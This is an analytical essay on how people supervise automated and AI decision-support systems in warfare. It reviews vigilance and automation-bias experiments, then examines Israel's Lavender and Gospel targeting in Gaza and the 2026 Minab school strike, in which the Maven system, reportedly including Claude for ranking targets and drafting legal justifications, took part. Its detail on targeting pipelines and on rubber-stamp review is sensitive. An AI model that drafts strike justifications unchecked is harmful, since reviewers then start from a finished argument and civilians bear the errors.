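Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. Suppose a radar operator starts his shift with 84% hits and 16% false alarms. Those convert to about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. An hour later he has 69% hits and 7% false alarms, which convert to about 0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is still about 2. He can tell a signal from noise as well as before, but he has become more reluctant to report one.

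In many vigilance experiments the decline is of this kind, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. Sensitivity itself seems to drop only on very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events.

This makes it harder to blame the air-defence disasters on tired watchers. An operator who grows reluctant to report will miss an incoming missile, whereas the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries fired at aircraft that posed no threat. The research fits the Patriot cases better if the rare event the operator is watching for is a mistake by the computer. An operator who has seen the software classify hundreds of tracks correctly may want more evidence of an error than he can get in the minute he has to act.

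On some monitoring tasks, performance declines little over time. In work the review describes, Adams and his associates had people watch between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance barely fell, although they missed signals throughout. But when Jerison had people watch three displays, their performance declined from the first signal. Practice can also help. After Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials, until the search became automatic, performance held steady for the whole session. Nobody has fully explained why complexity sometimes prevents the decline and sometimes worsens it, so these results don't predict how a crew will perform in a control room full of screens.

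Watching is also tiring, so a quiet shift can wear out a crew even when they have almost nothing to do. Volunteers who watched for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated, partly automated car detected fewer of them as the drive went on, and reported high workload and stress.

Soldiers on watch face much rarer signals than the people in these experiments. They probably do worse as a result, because people detect a smaller share of signals, and detect them more slowly, when signals are rarer. Danger may not keep soldiers more alert than volunteers, since the Biscay radar operators were at war and their lapses were the reason for the research.

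### Supervising a machine that usually works

Patriot operators supervise a computer that monitors for threats. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reproduced this arrangement for the US Navy with 24 adults and a simplified flight simulator. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges for faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The computer corrected the faults it detected. If it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The researchers told participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

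For one group, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9. People with the changeable computer were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with the steady computer caught far fewer, although both groups had done equally well when they watched the gauges without the computer's help. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The group used to a steady computer improved but still did worse than the other group.

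The steady computer made people complacent even when it performed poorly. It made no significant difference whether it missed two faults in every block or seven. Lyell and Coiera, in a review that *What is Human in Judgment?* cites, likewise report that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same gap from two experiments with 40 people. The two publications appear to overlap, so they are not fully independent evidence. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, the gap disappeared, and they caught failures very efficiently however reliable the computer had been.

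These participants missed faults because they had other work to do and had left the gauges to the computer. Bainbridge wrote about bored operators, and the gauge experiments suggest that busy people also stop checking, at least when the machine has behaved steadily and other tasks demand attention. The experiments don't show what happens when the checking itself is the heavy workload, as it would be for an analyst with a queue of recommended targets.

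A less attentive supervisor does not always make the human and machine together perform worse. If the machine catches a share r of the faults and the person catches a share p of the remainder, together they catch

r + (1 − r) × p

If a computer catches 9 of 16 faults and an alert supervisor catches 80% of the rest, together they catch 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.8, or about 91%. If the computer catches 14 of 16 and an inattentive supervisor catches only 30% of the rest (a figure invented for this example), together they catch 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.3, which is also about 91%. But if the computer stops working, the alert supervisor still catches 80% of the faults, while the inattentive one catches 30%.

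Inattention did worsen results in the experiment. The two groups' computers were equally reliable on average, but the people whose computer varied in reliability performed better together with it, especially after the shutdown.

The participants had only brief training and nobody's life depended on the gauges, so experienced crews might check more often. But a participant who looked at the right gauge could see the fault at once, while someone reviewing a target recommendation may look at a mistake and not recognise it.

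### Taking over after a failure

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to do the job the machine was doing. Researchers call a person's grasp of what is happening, and of what it means, situation awareness. In an experiment that automated a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies rules taken from specialists), low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. The amount of control people kept while the system was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Pooled results from 18 studies of process control, supervisory control and aviation similarly show that the more of a task the machine does, the less people know about the situation and the worse they recover from a failure.

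If people stay involved in a job when they keep part of it, a designer might do better to divide the work between operator and machine than to automate all of it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) used this reasoning to explore intermediate levels of automation in a simulated control task. The Patriot missile system's automatic mode is all-or-nothing, so it does not divide the work this way.

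But taking over is not always difficult. In another experiment in the Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues had young adults perform flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, let the computer do one task for ten minutes, and then returned it to them. The researchers repeated the cycle four times and found no significant drop in performance when people went back to manual control. While one task was automated, people also did better at some of the others, though the benefit shrank with practice.

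The two results are compatible because people took over under different conditions. In the Navy experiment they did so at a set time, after ten minutes in which nothing had gone wrong. In the navigation experiment the system had failed, so they had to work out what had happened before they could act. A military crew may face either situation. A drone pilot who takes the controls for a planned landing is in much the same position as the Navy's volunteers, but an air-defence operator who learns with a minute left that the computer has misread a track has to reassess the whole situation in that minute.

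The Navy experiment was also small, with six people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest loss. Participants showed signs of having stopped following the automated task closely. Afterwards they reported noticing 50% of the small irregularities in the automated tracking, 40% of those in the gauges and 25% of those in the fuel system.

### Skill

A laboratory session that lasts an hour or two cannot show skill fade. To measure it, researchers need to compare how well the same people work unaided before they start using the machine and after months or years of using it. They also need a comparison group that kept working without the machine. Otherwise, a fall in performance might be due to harder cases or a heavier workload.

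Such comparisons are easier to make in aviation and medicine than in war. An airline can put a pilot in a simulator and switch off the autopilot, and a hospital can check a doctor's findings against later tests. An army can score a gunner on a range, but it can't score an analyst's judgement of a target until somebody establishes who was in the building.

Indirect evidence suggests that a loss of skill would make people rely more on automation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI program's estimate on display. More experienced experts relied on the program less, as did those who had been more confident in their own answers when working alone. The paper also cites a study by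 Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis after software disagreed with them.

Practice helped Fisk and Schneider's volunteers stay attentive, and pathologists with more experience tended to be more independent. These findings suggest but do not show that a force whose people lose practice would miss more and defer more to machines. The experienced pathologists had chosen to stay in the profession and may always have been more independent. Rosbach and colleagues also did not follow anyone long enough to see whether using the program made them less skilled.

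The Fisk and Schneider result also seems to conflict with Hawley's doubt that anyone, however well trained, can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon. The most likely explanation is that the laboratory task was one that people can learn to do without thinking. Spotting a familiar shape among others can become automatic, but working out why a computer has labelled a friendly jet as a missile probably can't, because each case is different.

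Patriot also shows that many soldiers may lack skills because they never learned them, rather than because of skill fade. Its operators were drilled by rote and soon moved to other jobs, so they had little skill to lose. A veteran who has stopped practising can refresh an old ability, but a recruit who has only ever supervised the software has no earlier skill to recover. An army that tests its people only after the software arrives won't be able to tell whether they lost a skill or never had it.

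### What nine thousand people did with advice

To detect automation bias or algorithm aversion, a researcher must know how often the machine is right and how well people do without it, because following a machine's advice is not a bias if the machine is better than the person.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the largest experiments on the subject, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with 10 seconds to answer in the easier ones and 7 in the harder ones. In most of the timed rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The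 researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice in about 20% of cases, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. On their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and well-informed people come closest to trusting it the right amount.

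The curve appears in the study's data, but it only weakly supports that account. It counts every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures how easily people are swayed, even when they have good reason to be. The fall at the upper end also depends on a small number of people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions on AI fully correctly.

The participants also did little better than guessing. In practice rounds with no time limit and the aircraft in full view, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone with so little skill at the task would be sensible to listen to an adviser described as well trained, but a professional who can recognise the aircraft has more reason to rely on their own judgement.

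People followed a human adviser more often than an algorithm when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", but followed the algorithm more often when the adviser was described as still in training. They seem to tolerate incomplete training more readily in a machine than in a human analyst.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, describes the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

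The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
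| Classed as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in about 44% of rounds, which gives roughly 519 easier rounds with advice, close to the study's count of 516. For wrong advice alone, the study's statistical model puts the risk of being misled at about one in twelve for cadets and nearly one in five for civilians. By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to be misled.

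The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative, because the study counts people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received advice that agreed and kept the same answer therefore appears to count as averse to algorithms. Cadets received correct advice in only about half of the rounds, so rejecting it in 44% of all rounds would mean rejecting nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. It is much more likely that most of these cadets had been right from the start. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore does not show that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, although the researchers conclude that it does.

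The gap between cadets and civilians on wrong advice is better evidence, but its cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI make cadets more careful. Cadets did know more about AI and were more sceptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed. Yet in the statistical analysis, belonging to the West Point group predicted who would follow wrong advice, while knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it did not, so the survey did not measure well whatever made the cadets more careful.

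Several other differences could have contributed. The cadets could mostly do the task, while the civilians did little better than guess. The statistical comparison adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure ability only roughly. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar to many people. The researchers argue that the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. They may be right, but only testing civilians again would confirm it. Finally, the cadets were the 45% of their class who accepted the course director's invitation in return for a little extra credit.

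One finding does suggest that the cadets used good judgement. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Civilians in the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. But the descriptions were only labels, and the "tested" adviser's advice was no more likely to be right. Cadets who respond sensibly to information about testing will be misled if that information is wrong.

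The experiment differs most from military practice in the order of events. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while someone reviewing recommended targets usually starts from the software's answer and may never form a separate opinion. The design also could not test whether people overlook what a machine fails to flag, as Parasuraman's participants did. The experiment took a median of 12 minutes, so it cannot show what happens late in a long shift. The cadets were also students, and serving officers have more experience but also have superiors waiting for an answer.

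### Does a shortage of time increase reliance?

The argument about machine-speed warfare assumes that people lean on machines more when they have less time. The evidence for this is mixed.

After AI advice, participants in the nine-country survey changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. They had three seconds less in these rounds, but the picture also hid one of the aircraft's features completely, and the harder rounds always came last. The increase could therefore come from the shorter time, the missing information or fatigue. It was similar after advice from a human, at about 4 points, so it is not evidence that the harder rounds made people especially likely to follow a machine.

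Rosbach and colleagues separated the effects of time pressure and difficulty more carefully by having pathologists judge half of the images under a time limit. The pathologists performed better overall with AI support, which also offset some of the decline that time pressure caused when they worked alone. But in about 7% of cases, a wrong estimate from the program led a pathologist to abandon a correct one. Earlier studies in other medical specialties had found rates between 6% and 11%.

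Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent. It made them worse, because the experts' final answers ended up further from the truth. To see how that can happen, it helps to measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells and the program suggests 60%. If she settles on 46%, she has given the program's advice a weight of 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3, which is roughly the average weight people give advice. If she settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. If the true figure is 40%, her final estimate is off by 6 points in the first case and 10 in the second. Relying more on the program can therefore make errors larger without making them more frequent. The pathologists gave the program's estimate almost as much weight as their own, and gave it more when time was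 short.

Other experiments have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation under time pressure, and work by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. This may be because advice takes time to read and weigh. Hurried people may ignore advice if they have already formed a view, but if they start from the machine's answer, they may not have time to form their own. If so, the effect of speed depends on how a military arranges the work, and giving the machine's answer first, as is usual for recommended targets, is riskier.

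The pathology experiment was small and did not involve combat. But some military judgements are also estimates on a scale, such as how many civilians are probably inside a building. A hurried officer who never reverses a decision because of the software might still shift an estimate too far toward a wrong number it gives.

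## Target recommendations in Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) bombed Gaza with the help of two decision-support systems. Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings and other sites to strike. For most targets in Gaza, the IDF did not face the kind of deadline an air-defence crew does, so the campaign shows what can happen to human review when the attacker has more control over the pace.

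Israel has published little about either system. Describing military technology without permission is a crime there, so most of what outsiders know comes from soldiers and officers who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### What the two systems did

The IDF keeps a "target bank", a list of places and people it may attack, with precise coordinates. Before the war, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, in 2021, wanted to speed this up. In a book on humans and machines, written under a pen name, he argued that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in wartime. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the author was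 the unit's commander.

The Gospel searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. Its image recognition could spot small changes across years of satellite images, such as disturbed farmland where Hamas might have buried a launcher. A former military leader told the Post that this reduced a week's work to 30 minutes.

Lavender looked for people who resembled known militants. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, according to Fortune (2024). It raised a person's score for sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant, often changing address or phone number, or appearing in Hamas files. The data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers.

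The usual division, in which Lavender finds people and the Gospel finds things, is slightly too simple. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes the Gospel as a system for non-human targets such as bridges, tunnels and power installations. But the Post calls it an umbrella system that drew on the estimates of other algorithms, and +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reported in late 2023 that it helped the army strike homes where a single junior Hamas member lived. A recommendation to strike a house because of who sleeps there is harder for an analyst to check, since a picture can show a tunnel entrance but not whether a man belongs to Hamas.

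Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. Software may not account for all of it. Kohavi was describing a new Targeting Directorate in that interview, which The Jewish Press (2024) quotes, so the army had also reorganised the work.

### From a score to a strike

The table follows a person whom Lavender has flagged. A site that the Gospel has proposed joins the same path at the human check.

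| Step | What happens | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Phone intercepts, drone and satellite images and older files feed a shared database | Analysts decide whom to label a known militant and can correct old records |
| Score | Lavender compares each person with known militants | Engineers choose what raises a score and can test samples for mistakes |
| Threshold | People above a chosen score become potential targets | Commanders can raise or lower the cut-off |
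| Human check | An analyst reviews the recommendation | The analyst can open the underlying intelligence and reject it |
| Location | Phone data show when the target has reached a particular place | Soldiers can listen to calls to confirm who is speaking |
| Civilian estimate | A model estimates how many people are in the building | Officers can send a drone or trace residents' phones |
| Strike | An officer approves the attack | The officer can refuse, wait or ask for a new check |

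To locate targets, the army had a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which purports to determine when a target is somewhere the army can attack him, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024). Abraham told Democracy Now! that its purpose was to help the army attack people when they were at home at night with their families.

The threshold for including someone on the list matters more than any single review, because a commander who moves it can add or remove thousands of names, while an analyst who rejects a recommendation removes only one. Nobody outside the army can see where the threshold stood on a given day.

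### Twenty seconds or five hours

Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call drew on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. One of them described human reviewers as a "rubber stamp". He said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just enough to confirm that it was a man (reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender*, 2024).

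The IDF rejected this account in a statement quoted by IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and said its analysts had information-management tools. Israel has also compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"*.

Two larger investigations followed in December 2024. The Post published one, and the New York Times published the other, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024).

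| Account | Who spoke | How people checked Lavender's names |
|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine and Local Call | Six intelligence officers | About 20 seconds each, mostly to confirm that the target was male |
| Washington Post | More than a dozen people familiar with the systems | Vetting took between three minutes and five hours. The army cut the required human sources from two to one, and some soldiers skipped corroboration |
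| New York Times | More than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped vet, approve or strike targets | Practice varied by unit. Some officers had to overhear the person discussing his role in Hamas's military wing, while three said a listing in Lavender was enough |
| IDF | Official statements | Officers always verified the information, and superiors would have overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone |

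These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The IDF describes what its policy required, and most of the officers describe what their units did, so both can be right if some units ignored the policy. Practice also changed over time. Common Dreams quotes one of the officers Abraham interviewed, identified only as B., who said that a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds", but that his colleagues had done checks at first. The figures may also measure different tasks, because reading an analyst's finished file before approving a strike takes less time than compiling it.

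It is less clear what Lavender is. Three people told the Post that it estimated each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group, which the IDF denies. The Times describes it as a database of phone numbers and addresses. Both descriptions would fit a spreadsheet with a column for scores, but calling it a spreadsheet would not make the scores more reliable.

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect" and write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite only the Post's investigation, which doesn't support their claim that the reports are likely incorrect. The Post reported longer reviews, but it also quoted a soldier who said that troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all, and another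 person who said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. The evidence fits a narrower criticism of Abraham's account, that 20-second reviews happened in some units but were not the rule everywhere.

The second half of their judgment is stronger. At the start of the war, someone with authority reduced the required number of human sources from two to one, so a reviewer who then accepted one source was following the rule. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also emphasises procedure, noting that operators could choose to defer to the system. However, the footnote equates the accepted confidence levels with Israel's rules of engagement. These are separate decisions, because the confidence levels concern how sure an officer must be that a man is a militant, while the rules of engagement concern how many bystanders may die in a strike on him.

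### What a 10% error rate would mean

The officers told Abraham that the army knew about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, the number of people wrongly on it would be

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700.

The 10% error rate must refer to the people on Lavender's list, and according to the officers it came from checking a sample of them. Fortune expresses the same figure as 90% accuracy, which could also mean that Lavender misclassified 10% of everyone it scored. But more than a million people lived in northern Gaza alone, and wrongly flagging 10% of a million civilians would produce 100,000 names, nearly three times the reported list.

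A sample gives only an approximate rate. If the army checked 300 names at random and found 30 mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people. Other problems could mean the true number is even further from 3,700.

The most important factor is the threshold, the score above which a person is put on the list. People with very high scores closely resemble known militants, while those just above the threshold resemble them less. Suppose 4% of the 10,000 highest-scoring people are mistakes, and 20% of the next 27,000. The whole list then has 400 + 5,400, or 5,800 mistakes, nearly 16%. A check done when the list was short would have missed most of them. Commanders set the threshold, so they can always get more targets by lowering it and accepting more mistakes.

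The checkers also needed a definition of a militant. If the army's records wrongly labelled a civil defence worker as a Hamas member, Lavender would learn to flag people like him, and a checker using the same records would count those flags as correct. Six officers told the Times that the databases sometimes held outdated information.

On 13 October, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza to leave within 24 hours. This gave hundreds of thousands of ordinary families reason to change address, which was one of the things that raised a Lavender score. Unless the army adjusted for this, an error rate measured before people moved would understate how often Lavender made mistakes afterwards.

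None of these figures is a count of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list and a careful reviewer could have removed some of the mistakes. A reviewer who only confirmed that the target was male would have caught few, since a misidentified man would pass. The 10% also excludes mistakes made later in the process. Kingsley and his colleagues report that in November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, another militant group, seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

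### Estimating who was in the building

Officers also had to estimate how many civilians a strike would endanger. A careful estimate might involve hacking the target's phone to hear who was near him, or tracing the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. For most low-ranking targets early in the war, officers used a much simpler method. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels. It then assumed that the people in a given building had left at the same rate as their neighbours:

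people inside = pre-war residents × share of the sector's population still there.

A soldier told the Post that his unit used a program of this kind for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program showed a green light if a building's occupancy was 25% or less, and that was enough to pass the building to a commander for a decision.

On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The IDF said it was aiming at a tunnel. Even at the 25% limit, the formula would give 16 × 0.25, or four people. Two surviving brothers told the Times that relatives had moved in, bringing the number inside to 52, and that at least 42 people died. The formula fails in such cases because during a war people crowd into the remaining houses. It also counts anyone with a dead phone as absent, and phone reception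 had failed across Gaza several hours before the strike.

A commander who saw only the green light would have needed different information, such as drone footage of the house, to find this mistake, rather than more time looking at the screen. Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance that November and December, but internal assessments found that little changed for several weeks.

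### Tempo, policy or trust

The tempo of strikes was high. Eleven officers and officials told the Times that the air force went through much of its target bank within days, and five officers said that the army encouraged many officers to propose a certain number of new targets each day. The IDF announced on 2 November that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 460 a day, one every three minutes. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian, calculated a peak of roughly two targets a minute. That rate can only have lasted for short bursts, because a full day of it would mean 2,880 targets, and the IDF counted 2,687 in the first five days combined.

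But commanders had some choice about how fast to go. The target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If 100 of them had only checked Lavender's names, for 12 hours a day at 30 minutes a name, they would have finished all 37,000 in about 15 days. At 20 seconds a name, they would have finished in about two hours. These assumptions are generous, since the soldiers also had to vet the Gospel's recommendations and would have had to locate each person again before a strike. Still, a force willing to wait a few weeks could probably have reviewed the list properly.

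Eight officers said that hours often passed between the estimate of civilian risk and the strike, so there was often time to check the target again. The army also allotted time according to a target's importance. It gave several elite units more time to find senior Hamas figures, while most units got very little time to find tens of thousands of low-ranking militants.

Policy explains much of this. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, before the target bank ran low, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached ten. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat, including a possible invasion by Hamas's allies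 in Lebanon. The order created a need for thousands more names.

The civilian limit probably also mattered more to the death toll than Lavender's mistakes did. Ten strikes under the October order could endanger up to 200 civilians, while a 10% error rate would mean one wrongly identified target. Two strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, show the effect of policy, since Israel had known who he was since at least 2014 and did not need Lavender to find him. Before bombing his home that year, Israel telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile, and nobody died. It attacked him again on 10 October 2023 without warning, and his brother said the bomb killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family.

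There is less evidence that people trusted the machine, though some soldiers clearly did. *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, quotes one who had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and added that the machine "did it coldly". According to +972 Magazine (2024), the army treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision. Three people told the Post that Sariel and other leaders at Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists and removed several commanders they considered resistant to AI, even though an audit had found one language tool less accurate than a human officer.

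Some of the apparent trust in these systems was a lack of information. Reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. An officer who doesn't know that advice came from a machine cannot take into account how well tested the system is, as the West Point cadets did. If commanders knew that one name in ten was wrong and went ahead anyway, they were accepting a known risk to other people rather than showing automation bias. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would do little to change that decision.

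Of the three explanations, policy is the best documented, because Kingsley and his colleagues reviewed military orders and verified them with officers who knew their contents. Policy also produced much of the campaign's pace. But permission to bomb low-ranking fighters would have been less useful without a way to find them. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that AI refilled the target bank quickly enough for the campaign to continue without a break. The software may also have encouraged commanders, as some of the Post's sources argue, to adopt a policy that would have been impractical a decade earlier.

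Commanders could evidently slow the pace of strikes. From 5 November 2023, an officer who wanted to put more than ten civilians at risk to kill a low-ranking militant had to get special approval first, unless the militant was an immediate danger to Israeli ground troops. By late January the leadership had extended this requirement to almost every deadly strike. The monthly number of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 in October and November to under 2,500 between February and May. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the rules, because Israel was also conserving ammunition amid international criticism.

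### What only the IDF's records could settle

How long reviews took should be one of the easier facts to establish. If the software logged when analysts opened each file, how long they spent on it and whether they approved it, the logs would show how common 20-second reviews were and how often analysts rejected a recommendation. A record of changes to Lavender's threshold would show whether commanders lowered it when they wanted more targets. An outsider would need the sample, its date and the checkers' definition of a militant to judge the 10% figure.

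The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. Testing that claim would require comparing who died in strikes with and without the tools, under the same limit on civilian deaths. The IDF itself may not have the data. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike afterwards.

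## The Minab school strike and the Maven Smart System, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a southern Iranian city near the Strait of Hormuz. US planners had prepared that day's targets with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American software company Palantir. Journalists have traced the mistake behind the strike from a database entry to the missiles, although the Pentagon has not released its own investigation. Outsiders could seldom trace a single mistake this fully in Gaza, even though soldiers described how their units handled thousands of recommendations.

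### What Maven does

Maven grew out of a Pentagon project, begun in 2017, to have software identify objects in drone video. Palantir built the present system under a $1.3 billion contract, and it covers most of the targeting cycle. According to Military Times, it combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets, recommends weapons and produces strike packages (plans for attacking a set of targets). NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarizes a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, reports that the system has more than 150 data inputs.

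Maven also contains Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, New York Times reporting carried in the Oman Observer, says that Claude does not directly create targets. Both accounts can be true, because a program can rank a list without adding to it. Nobody has disclosed whether Claude ranked the Minab site or drafted legal text about it. If Claude did draft legal text, the lawyer who reviewed the strike would have started from a finished argument in favour, with less reason to form a separate opinion first.

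The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in Iran. According to Bloomberg, the military had listed the school's site as a base for years, the entry went into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. By this account, the error was already in the military's list, though the word "generating" could suggest that Maven found the school by itself and mistook it for a base.

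This makes a widely quoted statistic about Maven's accuracy less relevant than it looks. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather. Those figures are old for this technology. They also measure how well Maven recognises objects in images, and even perfect recognition would not have corrected a wrong label in a database.

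Before the war, Maven's reputation rested largely on saving staff. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven had matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such a saving can also reduce the human attention each target gets. If a list has 1,000 targets, 2,000 people working one 12-hour shift can spend 24 hours of labour on each target, while 20 people can spend about 14 minutes. Much of the larger cell's labour probably went into chores worth automating, such as moving data between systems. But some of it put extra people in front of each target, and any of them might have known something about the place.

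### A thousand targets on the first day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, roughly three times the daily average of about 340 over the first 38 days, when they hit over 13,000 in total. Israel's campaign in Gaza averaged about 540 targets a day over its first five days. Militaries may count targets differently, so the comparison is rough, but Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, also found that the first days of the Iran war involved far more targeted sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign (The Intercept, 2026). Airwars cautioned that one cannot predict how many civilians a campaign will harm from the number of targets alone.

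The Trump administration set this pace. Officials told Bloomberg that it ordered an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise targets. According to The New Indian Express, negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Maven helped them by shortening tasks from hours to minutes.

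The planners had a military reason to hit so much at once, because they hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. That explains why the strikes had to come close together, but not why they had to come that week. Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan, especially when a government starts the operation by choice. Because buildings don't move, the planners could have taken a doubtful one off the first day's list and checked it on the second with little harm to the operation, unless they believed that something inside was about to be used against them.

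### How a school kept a military label

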